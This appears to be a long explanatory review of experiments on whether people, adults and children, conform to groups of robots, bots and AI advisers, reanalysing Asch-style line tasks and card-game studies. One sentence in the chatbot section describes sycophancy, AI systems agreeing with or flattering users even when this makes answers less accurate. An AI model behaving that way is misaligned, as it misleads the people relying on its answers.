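# Conformity to machine majorities: do people yield to groups of robots, bots and AI advisers?

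## What counts as conforming to a machine majority, and how is it measured?

Conformity means changing one's answer or behaviour to match a group. Psychologists have studied it among people since at least the 1930s. In the past decade or so, some researchers have begun replacing the human group with machines, to test whether people conform to a machine majority as they do to a human one. A machine majority is a group of robots, bots or AI agents that outnumber a person and all give the same answer or opinion.

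A count of wrong answers cannot show whether someone conformed to a group of robots, because the same wrong answer can have different causes. Suppose a woman sits at a table with three small robots and has to say which of three numbered lines on a screen is as long as a reference line. The answer is clearly line 3, but each robot says "two", and when her turn comes she says "two" as well. She may have misread the lines, or reasoned that a machine with a camera measures length better than she does. She may also have known that the answer was 3 but felt foolish being the odd one out, or suspected that the experimenter wanted her to play along.

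### Asch's line task

The usual way to separate these explanations goes back to Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, who ran the human version in the early 1950s. In the procedure described in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), a male college student joins a group of other students, usually seven to nine, for an experiment on visual judgement. The seat left for him is next to last in the speaking order. The experimenter shows two cards, one with a single line and one with three numbered lines, and each student in turn calls out the number of the line that matches. For two rounds everybody agrees. On the third round the single line is 3 inches long, and everyone ahead of him picks a line of 3¾ inches.

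The others all work for the experimenter. One of them has the answers on a small card and the rest follow his lead. Asch told them to speak clearly, not to look straight at the student and not to act surprised at his answers, so the pressure comes almost entirely from the answers they give. There are 18 rounds. In 12 of them, the critical trials, the group is told to give the same wrong answer, choosing a line that differs from the correct length by ¾ inch to 1¾ inches. In the other six, the neutral trials, the group answers correctly.

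*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), which reports a robot version of Asch's task, cites his 1951 finding that people followed the group on about 32% of critical trials. His later series of 123 students gave 36.8%. Students varied widely around these averages. About a quarter never gave in, 27% did so on eight or more of the twelve trials, and the rest fell in between. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, argues that the experiment demonstrates independence at least as well as yielding, because 63.2% of the answers in the later series went against the group.

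### Taking out ordinary mistakes

To find out how often people misjudge lines on their own, Asch had 37 other students write down their answers without knowing anyone else's. Thirty-five made no errors on the critical comparisons, and the error rate for the whole group was 0.7%, which is the baseline for the 36.8%.

The neutral trials make the group look trustworthy, since participants would soon become suspicious of a group that was wrong every time. They also let researchers check whether company alone makes people worse at the task. A row of robots might distract people or make them nervous, which would lead to more mistakes whatever the robots answered. If errors rise only on the critical trials, the robots' answers must be the cause. Vollmer and colleagues use this reasoning when they compare people who sit with a group with people who judge alone, on both types of trial.

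Neutral trials could miss the effect of distraction, though, because the group gives the right answer just before the person speaks, and someone too distracted to look properly could repeat it. Asch's students may have had such help, since they made 3 errors in 738 neutral judgements with the group (0.4%), against 6 in 222 alone (2.7%). A stricter test of distraction would have the robots sit at the table and keep silent.

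With lines as easy as Asch's, the correction for ordinary error hardly matters: 36.8% minus 0.7% leaves 36.1 percentage points. On a harder task it matters a good deal. Suppose that people judging alone get 15% of the critical items wrong, and that people who have just heard a wrong majority get 40% wrong. The group has then added 25 percentage points, not 40. One can go a step further and ask what share of the answers that would have been right the group turned wrong. Only 85 in every 100 were there to be turned, so the sum is

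(0.40 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.29

or 29%. A researcher could report 40%, 25 points or 29% from one and the same set of answers, and comparisons between experiments go astray when one of them uses the raw figure and the other a corrected one. The 15% in this example is not fanciful, either. It is the error rate of a control group in Zaire that took a version of the line task.

Measured conformity also depends on which wrong answers are counted. With three lines to choose from, a person can err without giving the majority's answer. On the trials where Asch's majority picked the worst of the three lines, 81% of the errors matched the majority and 19% were compromises, in which the student chose the line that was wrong by less. Asch counted both as effects of the group, which was reasonable because people answering alone made almost no errors. When the task is hard, errors that don't match the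 group's answer may not be caused by the group.

### Reasons for going along

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) drew the distinction that the field has used ever since. Normative influence is going along with others in order to be accepted or to avoid standing out. Informational influence is going along because one takes their answers as evidence of what is true. The two usually occur together, since a unanimous group is awkward to contradict and is also, in ordinary life, very good evidence. Deutsch and Gerard remark that a person with closed eyes might safely bet his life on such a group's judgment.

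Conformity can be compliance, which is outward agreement without a change of belief, or conversion, which is a real change of belief. Normative influence tends to produce compliance and informational influence tends to produce conversion, but not always. Some students Asch interviewed still saw the lines correctly but trusted the majority more than their own eyes because they believed majorities are usually right. Others told him they had gone along so as not to spoil his results, which is deference to the experimenter more than to the group.

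Researchers have three main ways of separating these motives, and none of them is clean.

One way to separate normative from informational influence is to change the difficulty of the task. When the right answer is obvious, people have little to learn from the group, so any yielding looks normative. Informational influence is more plausible when the answer is hard to see. In a later experiment, Asch shrank the gap between the lines from ¾ inch to ¼ inch, and errors rose from about 26% to about 57%, though people would no doubt have made some of those errors alone. Vollmer and colleagues use the easy version and describe it as a test of normative conformity. That description rests on the assumption that nobody takes the group's word on an easy line, but Asch's interviews show that some students did.

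Experimenters can also let people answer in private, where they have nobody to impress. Asch had 14 students arrive "late" and write down their answers while the group spoke aloud as before. They made errors on 12.5% of critical trials, about a third of the usual rate. Deutsch and Gerard put students in separate booths with buttons and lights. Over 24 critical trials, these students made an average of 5.9 errors, modestly fewer than the 7.1 made by students who sat face to face with the group, though many had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. Students in the booths still made more errors than people make alone, which Deutsch and Gerard took as a sign of informational influence. When they promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, the average in the booths doubled to 12.5, apparently because the students now had teammates. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, unprompted,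 a sense of obligation to the others.

The last method is to ask the person again after the group has gone. If the person returns to the first answer, the agreement was compliance. If the new answer holds, it may be conversion, though it may also reflect a wish to look consistent, which is a strong motive. When Deutsch and Gerard had students write down their own judgement before hearing the group, on an unsigned sheet they could throw away, errors in the face-to-face condition fell from 7.1 to 1.7. Many experiments with AI also give people a reason to stand firm, because they record a first answer before showing the machines' answers and asking for a final one. Studies of advice often use this design and count how often a person drops the first answer for the adviser's.

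### The human baseline

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments that measured conformity to human majorities with Asch's line task, covering 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people followed the wrong majority on 29% of critical trials. The figure was 25% in the experiments that copied Asch's materials and used live confederates, compared with 36.8% in Asch's own work. Some control groups, including the Zairean one, made appreciable errors even when answering alone. Bond and Smith therefore subtracted the alone score from the group score in each experiment and divided the difference by the standard deviation of scores among the people under pressure. The pooled effect was 0.92 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology.

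Conformity in the American studies had declined since the 1950s. Across countries, conformity was higher in collectivist societies, where people put more weight on the group's goals than on their own. These cultural measures predicted conformity better than the size of the majority did. Women conformed somewhat more than men. In the American studies, people conformed less to majorities they saw as outsiders.

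In line with the theory, Bond and Smith expected less conformity where the majority could not learn the person's answer, but they found no significant difference across the studies. However, only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, and these differed from the rest in other respects. The direct comparisons by Asch and by Deutsch and Gerard are better evidence on this point, though they are small.

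The decline may not have continued, or may not have reached everywhere. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence*, ran the line task in Bern in 2021 with five confederates and found 33% errors on critical trials among people with no money at stake. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced this to 25%. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists their experiment as a success alongside one from Bosnia and Herzegovina, where participants followed the majority on 35.4% of critical trials. Some of the 33% in Bern is probably plain misjudgement, because the experiment had no group that judged alone and several comparisons were deliberately difficult, with errors ranging from 10% on one critical trial to 47% on another.

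The same experiment shows how to measure conformity where no answer is correct. Franzen and Mader asked five yes-or-no political questions and randomly varied whether the confederates answered yes or no. 72% of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the group said yes, compared with 29% when it said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points, which is the net share of people whose answer depended on the group's answer. This method can reveal an effect without a control group, but researchers need one to tell whether the group that said yes or the group that said no had more influence.

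In human groups, conformity depends heavily on the size of the majority. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) varied the number of opponents from one to fifteen. Participants erred on 3.6% of critical trials against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. With more opponents, the rate stayed between about 31% and 37%. Three opponents therefore seem to be enough for a fair test, which helps experimenters who have few robots. Across the American studies, Bond and Smith found more conformity with larger majorities, but they could not tell from their data whether conformity levels off early or keeps rising.

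The other feature is unanimity. When one group member, the dissenter, broke with the others and gave the right answer, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. When the dissenter chose a line even worse than the majority's, errors still fell to 9%. But if the dissenter answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, the student yielded about as often as people who had faced the majority alone from the start. Errors rose less if the dissenter left the room for an appointment instead.

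### What changes when the majority consists of machines

Deutsch and Gerard briefly considered the influence of machines long before anybody tested it with robots. They wrote that a person who judges two lines and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different result may well change her mind, but that one could call this normative influence only in a very roundabout way. On that view, people would follow a machine majority for the information it provides, not to avoid embarrassment. They should therefore follow it on hard questions if they think the machines competent, and ignore it when they can see the answer for themselves.

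The rival prediction comes from the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves developed in the 1990s. According to this hypothesis, people automatically apply social rules to machines. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they rated it on a different computer, as if to spare its feelings. In another, people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices. Vollmer and colleagues reason that if this response is automatic and involuntary, people of any age should conform to a group of social robots, even on lines they can judge perfectly well and even if they know the robots are machines.

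The two views therefore make different predictions about the easy line task. A weaker effect from robots would be hard to interpret, however, because people also conform less to human outsiders, and robots are extreme outsiders. If robots moved people half as much as humans do, machines could be either barely social or social but foreign. Social impact theory would predict an intermediate effect anyway. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) summarises the theory as treating conformity as a function of the number of sources, their strength (such as authority or expertise) and their closeness in space, time or social standing. The clearest evidence against the social-actor hypothesis would come from an experiment in which people conform to a human group but err no more often with robots than they do alone, with the same lines and the same sort of participants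 in each condition. Asch's 36.8% cannot replace that human group, since it comes from American male students about seventy years ago.

"Machine" also covers several different situations. Physical robots come closest to Asch's confederates, because they share a table with the participant and can turn their heads toward her and wait for her to speak. This makes them the machines most likely to exert normative influence. Asch stopped the experiment when a student suspected collusion, but everyone who meets a robot knows that somebody programmed its answers. Participants may therefore be complying with the programmer rather than the robot.

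Chatbots that people know to be chatbots usually present opinions and arguments. If a person changes her mind after reading messages from five of them, the arguments themselves may have persuaded her, so an experiment has to hold the arguments constant before it can attribute the change to the number of chatbots. It also has to prevent the chatbots from shifting toward her view through sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users even when this makes their answers less accurate.

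When AI advisers help with a factual task, such as reading a scan, following the majority is often sensible. Asch's group was wrong on every critical trial, so yielding always meant giving a wrong answer. AI advisers are right much of the time, so the useful measure is whether people follow them when they are right and resist when they are wrong. Agreement among advisers should count for more if they reached their answers independently. Five copies of one model may provide no more evidence than one copy. People may not take this into account, since many of Asch's students suspected that the others were just following the first speaker and still went along with them.

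Bots that pass as people differ from the other cases because the person believes she faces a human group. The social-actor hypothesis isn't needed here, and the human baseline should apply more or less directly. Some of that baseline comes from experiments in which the group's answers were simulated. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people sat in booths and saw what they took to be other students' answers as lights on a panel, which an accomplice controlled with hidden switches. Likewise, 39 of the 133 experiments that Bond and Smith pooled placed people in booths and gave them invented answers.

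## Do adults yield to a group of robots?

In *A peer pressure experiment*, Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues (2014) at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand had adults do Asch's line task beside four Nao robots. The Nao is a plastic humanoid about 58 cm tall, with a voice and a movable head, and is often used in robotics research. Other participants did the task beside four human actors. With both ambiguous and clear lines, people conformed to the actors, but the team detected no conformity to the robots.

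Beckner, Racz and colleagues (2016), in *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots*, describe what is apparently the same experiment in more detail. To make the robots seem like individuals, the researchers gave each one its own outfit and sat it in the chair that one of the actors used, and it spoke with that actor's recorded voice. When a student came in, the robots greeted her and turned their heads towards her. The only free chair was the last in the row, so she always answered fifth.

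The group answered correctly in three warm-up rounds and then gave the wrong answer in the next 30, first on 15 ambiguous comparisons and then on 15 clear ones. The team had picked both sets from 107 comparisons that other students judged alone. The ambiguous ones were the 15 that caused the most mistakes, and nobody had much trouble with the clear ones. 23 students sat with the actors, 19 sat with the robots and 18 judged the lines alone. On the clear lines, students made errors 2% of the time when alone and 1% with the robots.

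The students who sat with a group also did a language task. The robots or actors gave the past tenses of a series of verbs, always with the regular ending "-ed", even where English doesn't allow it ("runned"). The student then had to give the past tense of a different verb. A separate set of 18 students did this task alone. The share of answers with a regular ending was:

| Type of verb | Alone | With four robots | With four people |
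|---|---|---|---|
| Only an irregular past tense, such as "run" | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Both forms in use, such as "dive" | 39% | 43% | 59% |

The actors raised these figures by 21 and 20 percentage points. The robots raised them by 5 and 4 points, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Beckner and colleagues had expected the robots to have some influence, though less than the actors.

### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

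Vollmer and colleagues stayed closer to Asch's procedure, using his line lengths and his mix of critical and neutral trials. They randomly assigned 60 adults, 20 per condition, to judge the lines alone, with three human confederates or with three Nao robots. The experimenter called the robots Snap, Crackle and Pop and made eye contact with each while explaining the task. The robots blinked and fidgeted, and after answering they sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half, which the team intended as mild social pressure.

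Accuracy on the critical trials fell sharply with the human group but not with the robots. With the human group, 83% of the wrong answers on these trials matched the confederates' answer. Accuracy on the neutral trials was about the same in all three conditions, so the presence of a group alone did not make people worse at the task.

The size of these effects matters more than whether they were significant. Vollmer and colleagues report them in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of correct answers for each wrong one. The human group lowered the log-odds of a correct answer on critical trials by 1.64 (standard error 0.30), which cut the odds to about a fifth of their former value (e^−1.64 ≈ 0.19). A person who would get 90% right alone has odds of 9 to 1. With three people giving the wrong answer, her odds would drop to about 1.7 to 1, or 64% right.

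With the robots the change was +0.26, with a standard error of 0.37. People were therefore slightly more accurate with the robots than alone, but the difference is well within what chance could produce. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

0.26 ± 1.96 × 0.37 = −0.47 to 0.99

The same calculation for the human group gives −2.23 to −1.05. The two ranges don't overlap, so the robots clearly had less influence than the people did, though they may still have had some. At the lower end of the robots' range, the person who gets 90% right alone would get 85% right with the robots, a loss of 5 percentage points. The loss for the human group is 26 points.

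The true range is wider still if the regression treated each person's twelve answers as independent, because someone who yields once is likely to yield again. Vollmer and colleagues calculated that their sample gave them a 78% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so they would probably have missed a small one.

Groups of 20 people are therefore too small to support the title's claim that adults "resist". When the lines are easy to judge, three small robots influence adults much less than three people do, and perhaps not at all. This is still a problem for the strong form of the computers-as-social-actors hypothesis, but a weaker form, in which robots exert a small fraction of the pressure that people do, could still be true.

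The Canterbury data are compatible with an even larger effect of robots. In a model that combines lines and verbs, the robots raised the log-odds of matching the group on clear items by 0.59 (standard error 0.84). The interval runs from −1.06 to 2.24, and an effect at the top of it would multiply the odds of agreeing with the robots by about nine. The actors' effect was larger still, at 3.88, so this experiment also shows that people have more influence than robots, but it does not rule out some influence from robots.

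Participants may also have had an easy explanation for the robots' mistakes. Those in the robot condition read on their information sheet that the research was about visual discrimination in humans and robots. Someone who then heard three robots misjudge an obvious line could conclude that robots see badly. It is much harder to explain why three adults with normal eyesight would all make the same mistake. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how good participants thought the robots' eyesight was. They also suggest that adults might form social bonds with adult-sized robots but not with small ones.

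However, some of Asch's students yielded to a group they knew was wrong. If robots exert the same kind of pressure as people, then the robots' poor eyesight cannot be the whole explanation. Few adults seem to mind openly disagreeing with three Naos.

### A game without clear answers

In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) suspected that earlier experiments had failed because the right answer was too obvious. They replaced the lines with a version of Dixit, a card game with dreamlike pictures in which players choose the card that best fits a word such as "irony" or "beauty". Thirty people, mostly Yale students and local residents, each played 20 rounds with three MyKeepons, 15 cm snowman-shaped foam robots originally sold as toys. The researchers gave each robot its own clothes, name and voice.

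In each round, a fourth robot, the "game master", appeared on a video screen and announced the word. The participant picked one of six cards on a tablet, and the robots appeared to do the same. For half the participants, the shared screen then showed how many players had chosen each card, but not who had chosen it. The other half saw only the cards. Everyone could then keep their first choice or change it. Finally, the game master announced the correct card, and the screen showed each player's final choice by name.

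In six critical rounds, the researchers had selected two plausible cards in advance, and all three robots chose whichever one the participant had not. The robots said nothing during these rounds, so they could influence her only through the marks on the screen. The game master declared the robots right in three of these rounds and the participant's first choice right in the other three.

Participants who saw the robots' choices switched to the robots' card in 29% of critical rounds, while those who did not see them switched in 6%. Two thirds of the first group switched at least once, compared with a fifth of the second. With 15 people in each condition, the means and standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 38 percentage points for the difference in switching rates. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but the difference is hard to explain by chance.

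The 29% measures something rather different from the 37% that Asch found, although Salomons and colleagues describe the two figures as similar. Asch's students gave answers that most of them could see were wrong. The card players were choosing between two reasonable guesses about what a game master had in mind, and it is often sensible to change such a guess after hearing three other opinions.

It is also unclear how much the robots themselves contributed, because the comparison group saw no one else's first choices. Participants might have switched just as often if the marks had come from three strangers in another room or from a computer program.

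Seeing a robot conform may also have encouraged some participants to do the same. In rounds 2 and 4, before the first critical round, one robot switched from its own card to the one the other two robots had chosen. The researchers included this to show that players could change their answers, but only participants who could see the first choices could see the robot switch.

### What happened when the robots were wrong

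The game master announced the correct card after every round, so participants could track the robots' accuracy. Participants who had switched to the robots' card switched again in the next critical round 55% of the time if the card had proved right, and 29% of the time if it had proved wrong. More than half of those who followed the robots to a wrong answer never followed them again. One participant wrote that he or she had expected robots to be good at the task, but later "completely disregarded" their answers because they were mostly wrong.

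These percentages come from very few decisions. Fifteen people faced six critical rounds each and switched in 29% of them, or about 26 times. Participants who had kept their own card in one critical round switched in the next about 25% of the time, whether or not they had been right to keep it. People who had followed the robots therefore seem to have returned to the same rate as everyone else after the robots had misled them, without becoming especially distrustful.

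The words and correct answers were also the same for everybody, so the effect of a failure is mixed up with the effect of the word that came next. The word in round 16, "control", was much easier than the other critical words. Every participant chose the card with a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. People would have stopped following the robots in that round whatever had happened in the critical round before it.

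Round 16 is still the experiment's best evidence about why people switched. The same robots disagreed with the same people in the same way, but had no effect when the answer seemed obvious. If participants had mainly wanted to avoid standing out, some should have yielded here too, as some people do in Asch's line task. But this was the only such round, and the robots had already made mistakes by then.

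### Pressure or information?

Salomons and colleagues asked participants whether the robots had made them change their answers, and why. Of those who saw the robots' choices, 69% said they thought the robots were more intelligent or that a majority was likely to be right. One person explained, "I assumed I wouldn't be the lone right one." Nobody mentioned peer pressure, and the explanations people gave point to informational influence.

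However, participants who saw the robots' choices reported more pressure to change their answers than those who did not, averaging 2.73 and 1.6 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw the choices, participants who reported more pressure also switched more often (a correlation of 0.63). People may be reluctant to admit in writing that a small foam robot intimidated them. Alternatively, they may have used "pressure" simply to describe finding out that three players disagreed with them. At least one participant changed answers to go against the robots, because of "feeling manipulated".

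In 2021 several members of the team tried to separate informational from normative influence. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues had 63 people play a game with three robots that again had no objective answers, and varied what participants learned about the robots' choices. To test for informational influence, they gave some participants more information about the robots' answers than others, and those with more information conformed more. To test for normative influence, they compared people who knew they were in the minority with people who did not. Those who knew conformed more and reported more pressure, and the more pressure people reported, the more often they conformed. The researchers concluded that robots exert both kinds of influence.

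The evidence for informational influence is straightforward, since people can only use answers they know about. The evidence for normative influence is less secure. A player who learns that she is alone against three others may feel exposed, but she also learns something about who is likely to be right, so she might change her answer even if she felt no embarrassment. The reports of pressure help, but they have the same weakness as in the first experiment. In a cleaner test, experimenters would tell all the players that they were in the minority and then vary whether the robots could see their final answers, as Asch did when he let some students write their answers down.

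### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most obviously in whether participants could be sure of the answer. When the lines were easy to judge, participants could see for themselves that the robots were wrong, which happened twelve times. In the card game, they could not check the robots' answer until the round was over. If adults treat a robot's answer mainly as evidence, they should ignore it when judging easy lines and use it in the card game, which is roughly what happened.

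The results for the ambiguous lines at Canterbury fit this explanation less well. People often got these 15 comparisons wrong, yet the robots had no detectable effect on the students' answers. The robots could not yet have lost credibility on the clear lines, because those came afterwards. Some students had already heard the robots say things like "runned", but the order of the two tasks made no significant difference.

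One possible reason is that people who are unsure of their own answer yield only if they also believe the robots are likely to do better, and the participants had little reason to think a Nao was good at judging lines on a distant screen. Several card players, by contrast, said they had assumed the robots would be good at the game. The effect may also have existed but been too small to detect with 19 people. The card game was better suited to detecting it because it recorded each person's first choice and then counted changes towards the robots. The Canterbury team had to compare the error rates of different people, on lines that people often misjudged anyway.

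An experiment in Kyoto suggests that enough robots can produce some conformity when the lines are hard to compare. Shiomi and Hagita (2019), in *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant’s Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, showed 54 adults lines that differed by only 1 to 3 mm and had two, four or six tabletop robots give wrong answers on 12 of 18 trials. Participants followed six robots significantly more often than they followed two or four. Nobody judged the lines alone, so it is unclear how many of the matching answers were ordinary mistakes. But everyone saw the same kind of line, so ordinary mistakes should have been about equally common in all three conditions.

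One robot always answered after the participant, so people had heard one, three or five wrong answers when their turn came. In Asch's groups, nearly all the increase in conformity came between one opponent and three, but in Kyoto the increase between one and three was not significant, and the rise came between three and five. People who faced six robots also did not report that the robots had influenced them more. A crowd of robots may have to be larger than a crowd of people to have an effect, but with about 18 participants in each condition the result needs repeating. Salomons and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same two researchers that did include people judging alone. It used Asch's line task and found no significant conformity to robots, whether or not the robots coordinated their movements.

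Factual questions are another way to vary certainty, because some people know the answer and others don't. *Social Conformity to Bots* (published January 2026, data from 2022) used three on-screen characters instead of physical robots. Seventy-two students at Heidelberg University answered 23 general-knowledge questions and later answered them again after seeing the characters' answers. The instructions clearly identified the characters as bots. All three bots agreed on 20 of the questions.

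The researchers measured each student's conformity as the share of possible switches towards the bots' answer that the student made, minus the share of possible switches away from it. The average was 63.4%. Students conformed more if they had done worse on the first attempt or said they knew less about history and geography, the subjects of most of the questions. Both results would be expected if people use the bots to fill gaps in their knowledge. The students also had good reasons to accept help, since their earnings depended mainly on the second attempt, when they had only 10 seconds per question, half as long as on the first.

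The 63.4% is probably too high as a measure of the bots' influence, because some students might have changed a guess anyway, and no group answered the questions twice without seeing the bots. It is also unclear how much the students thought of the bots as machines while they played. The bots had nicknames and realistic computer-generated faces, and when the researchers later asked students to describe the "others" in the game, about 90% did not call them bots.

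The 2018 card game also had no human group for comparison, unlike the line experiments, so its result is harder to interpret. The robots moved participants in 29% of critical rounds. If three human players had moved them in 30%, the result would mean that adults treat robots much like people when they are unsure. Had the human figure been 60%, it would mean that robots have about half as much influence as people.

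## Do children yield more than adults?

Vollmer and colleagues repeated their line experiment with 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in the Plymouth area. They randomly assigned 21 children to judge the lines alone and 22 to judge them alongside the three Naos, which again all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. The experimenter described the task as an "eye test".

This time the robots had an effect. On the critical trials, children who sat with the robots were less accurate than children who judged alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. The children with robots did slightly better on the neutral trials, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The University of Plymouth reports that children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots.

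### How large is the age difference?

Vollmer and colleagues did not test the difference between children and adults, although their paper's title contrasts the two. Subtracting one published coefficient from the other would not give that difference. Each coefficient measures how far a condition lies from the average of all the conditions in its own experiment, and only the adult experiment had a human group, which lowered that average. The calculations for adults above are therefore mistaken, because they use the coefficients as comparisons with people who judged alone.

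The number of wrong answers on the critical trials can be calculated from the paper's statistics. The counts below reproduce the published coefficients and standard errors, and the children's counts also match the university's percentages.

| Condition | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adults alone | 2 of 240 | 0.8% |
| Adults with three robots | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
| Adults with three people | 35 of 240 | 14.6% |
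| Children alone | 34 of 252 | 13.5% |
| Children with three robots | 65 of 264 | 24.6% |

Adults made slightly more mistakes with the robots than alone, but the difference was four mistakes and may well be due to chance. Other people influenced adults far more than the robots did.

The robots raised the children's error rate by 11 percentage points and the adults' by less than 2. Of the answers that would otherwise have been right, the robots turned 13% wrong among children and 2% among adults, while groups of people turned 14% wrong among adults. By this measure, three robots influenced children about as much as three people influenced adults.

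The contrast disappears if one compares odds instead of percentage points. With the robots, the odds of a wrong answer roughly doubled for children and tripled for adults. The adult figure is very imprecise because it rests on only eight mistakes, but these data still don't show that robots have a larger proportional effect on children. Percentage points are more useful for most practical purposes because they show how many extra wrong answers the robots caused.

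The two experiments also differed in more than the participants' age. The adults came to a university laboratory, received £4 and read the information sheet that may have made them doubt the robots' eyesight. The children got no such sheet, and they were at school, where an adult had asked them to take a test.

The children also found the lines harder. When judging alone, adults were wrong less than 1% of the time, while children were wrong on about 13% of critical trials. The task may therefore not have isolated normative influence in children. Adults followed robots in the card game, where they could not be sure of the answer, and some of the children may have followed them for the same reason. To separate age from certainty, researchers could give adults lines hard enough that they make as many mistakes alone as the children did.

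### Were the children distracted, or obeying an adult?

The children may have judged the lines badly because three talking robots in a classroom excited them. Vollmer and colleagues reject this explanation because accuracy did not fall on the neutral trials, although those trials can fail to detect distraction.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative. A child who isn't paying attention might pick either of the two wrong lines, but 48 of the 65 wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Children may find some wrong lines more tempting than others, so their mistakes might not have split evenly even without robots. But even if every mistake the children made alone had fallen on the line the robots would have chosen, the share of answers matching the robots' error would still have risen from 13% alone to 18% with the robots. Distraction is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

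The experimenter's authority is harder to rule out. The experimenter treated the robots as proper participants and had them answer first, so a child might have concluded that this adult expected her to take the robots' answers seriously. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that the robots would still be exerting peer pressure, because robots outside the laboratory also belong to people or organisations and may act on their behalf.

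In a school, an adult will nearly always have chosen the robot, so the combined influence of robot and adult matters in practice. But the adult's possible influence weakens the result as evidence that children respond to robots as peers. An experimenter could test for that influence by telling some children that the robots often make mistakes, or by having another child introduce the robots.

The robots' size may matter too. Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018) suggests that children may see a Nao as on their own level because of its appearance and height. The researchers raised the robots' seats for the adults to keep the difference in face height about the same in both experiments, but the Nao still looked like a small robot. Neither experiment used larger robots, so the result could reflect the match between robot and participant as much as the participant's age.

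### How much do children yield to other children?

Vollmer and colleagues did not include a comparison with a group of child peers because it is difficult to train several children to act convincingly as ordinary participants. Haun and Tomasello had earlier avoided that problem in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, a study of four-year-olds in Germany.

Four children from the same kindergarten sat in separate booths, each with a picture book. Every double page showed a family of three cartoon animals on the left ("daddy", "mummy" and "baby") and one of the three again on the right. The children took turns to say which animal was on the right. Three of the books were identical, but the fourth showed a different animal there on 12 of 18 pages. The child with the fourth book always answered last, so on those pages she heard three classmates honestly give an answer that contradicted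 what she saw.

Across 24 groups, the last child gave the majority's answer on 37.5% of these pages, although children made almost no mistakes when they pointed silently. In a second experiment with 18 groups, a lamp in the booth signalled whether the child should answer aloud or point so that only the experimenter could see. Children followed the majority 31.5% of the time when answering aloud and 9.3% when pointing. Most of their conformity was therefore compliance, and it was quite flexible, since the same child switched between public and private answers from one page to the next.

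In *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments*, Corriveau and Harris (2010) found a similar split when the majority were adults. Three- and four-year-olds who were always accurate alone sometimes agreed with adults who chose the wrong line as the longest. But when the children had to pick the longest strip to build a bridge, they relied on what they saw, even if they had deferred to the adults earlier.

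Younger children may yield more than older ones. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites an experiment by Walker and Andrade in which 85% of children aged 3 to 5 deferred to three classmates in Asch's task, compared with 42% of those aged 6 to 8. The older group is close in age to the children who sat with the Naos, but these figures seem to be shares of children rather than of answers, so we can't use them to tell whether classmates have more influence than robots. Haun and Tomasello also point out that the preschoolers had only two critical trials.

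The data on four-year-olds raise a statistical problem for the robot experiment. Some children conformed on most pages and others never did, so the standard error of the 37.5% figure was 7.5 percentage points, about 2.6 times what it would have been if all the answers had been independent.

Vollmer and colleagues' standard errors match a calculation that treats every answer as independent. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the 11-point rise in children's errors runs from about 4 to 18 points. If the children with robots differed from one another as much as the four-year-olds did, the interval would run from about −3 to 25 points, and the effect would no longer be statistically clear. The children with robots were older, though, and may have varied less. Vollmer and colleagues released each child's answers with the paper, so a reanalysis could settle how much they varied and whether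 the effect holds.

### Trusting one machine

Most studies of children and machines use a single robot or toy. These studies can show whether children believe a machine or do what it suggests, but not whether they yield because several machines agree.

Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It's OK*, tested 40 children aged 4 to 10 with My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that a researcher controlled remotely. The children first judged whether five acts were "OK" or "not OK". Two concerned morality, such as hitting another child, and three concerned conventions, such as standing up during story time. Some children then played noughts and crosses with the doll or an adult and judged the acts again, with their partner answering first and calling every act OK. A control group answered twice with no partner.

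Children changed more answers with the adult than with the doll, but the doll's effect was also statistically significant compared with the control group (p = 0.048). Williams and colleagues stress that the doll significantly changed answers to the moral questions but not to those about conventions. With only 12 children in the doll group and several statistical tests, this pattern could easily be due to chance. The typical child with the doll changed none of her moral answers and a third of her answers about conventions.

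The doll had no success when it encouraged children to break a rule. A researcher gave each child a box, asked the child not to look inside and left the room for five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult urged the child to open it. Children waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average with the doll, almost exactly as long as children left alone, and 3 minutes 51 seconds with the adult. Some children scolded the doll, including a boy who moved the box away from it and told it that it was "being very naughty".

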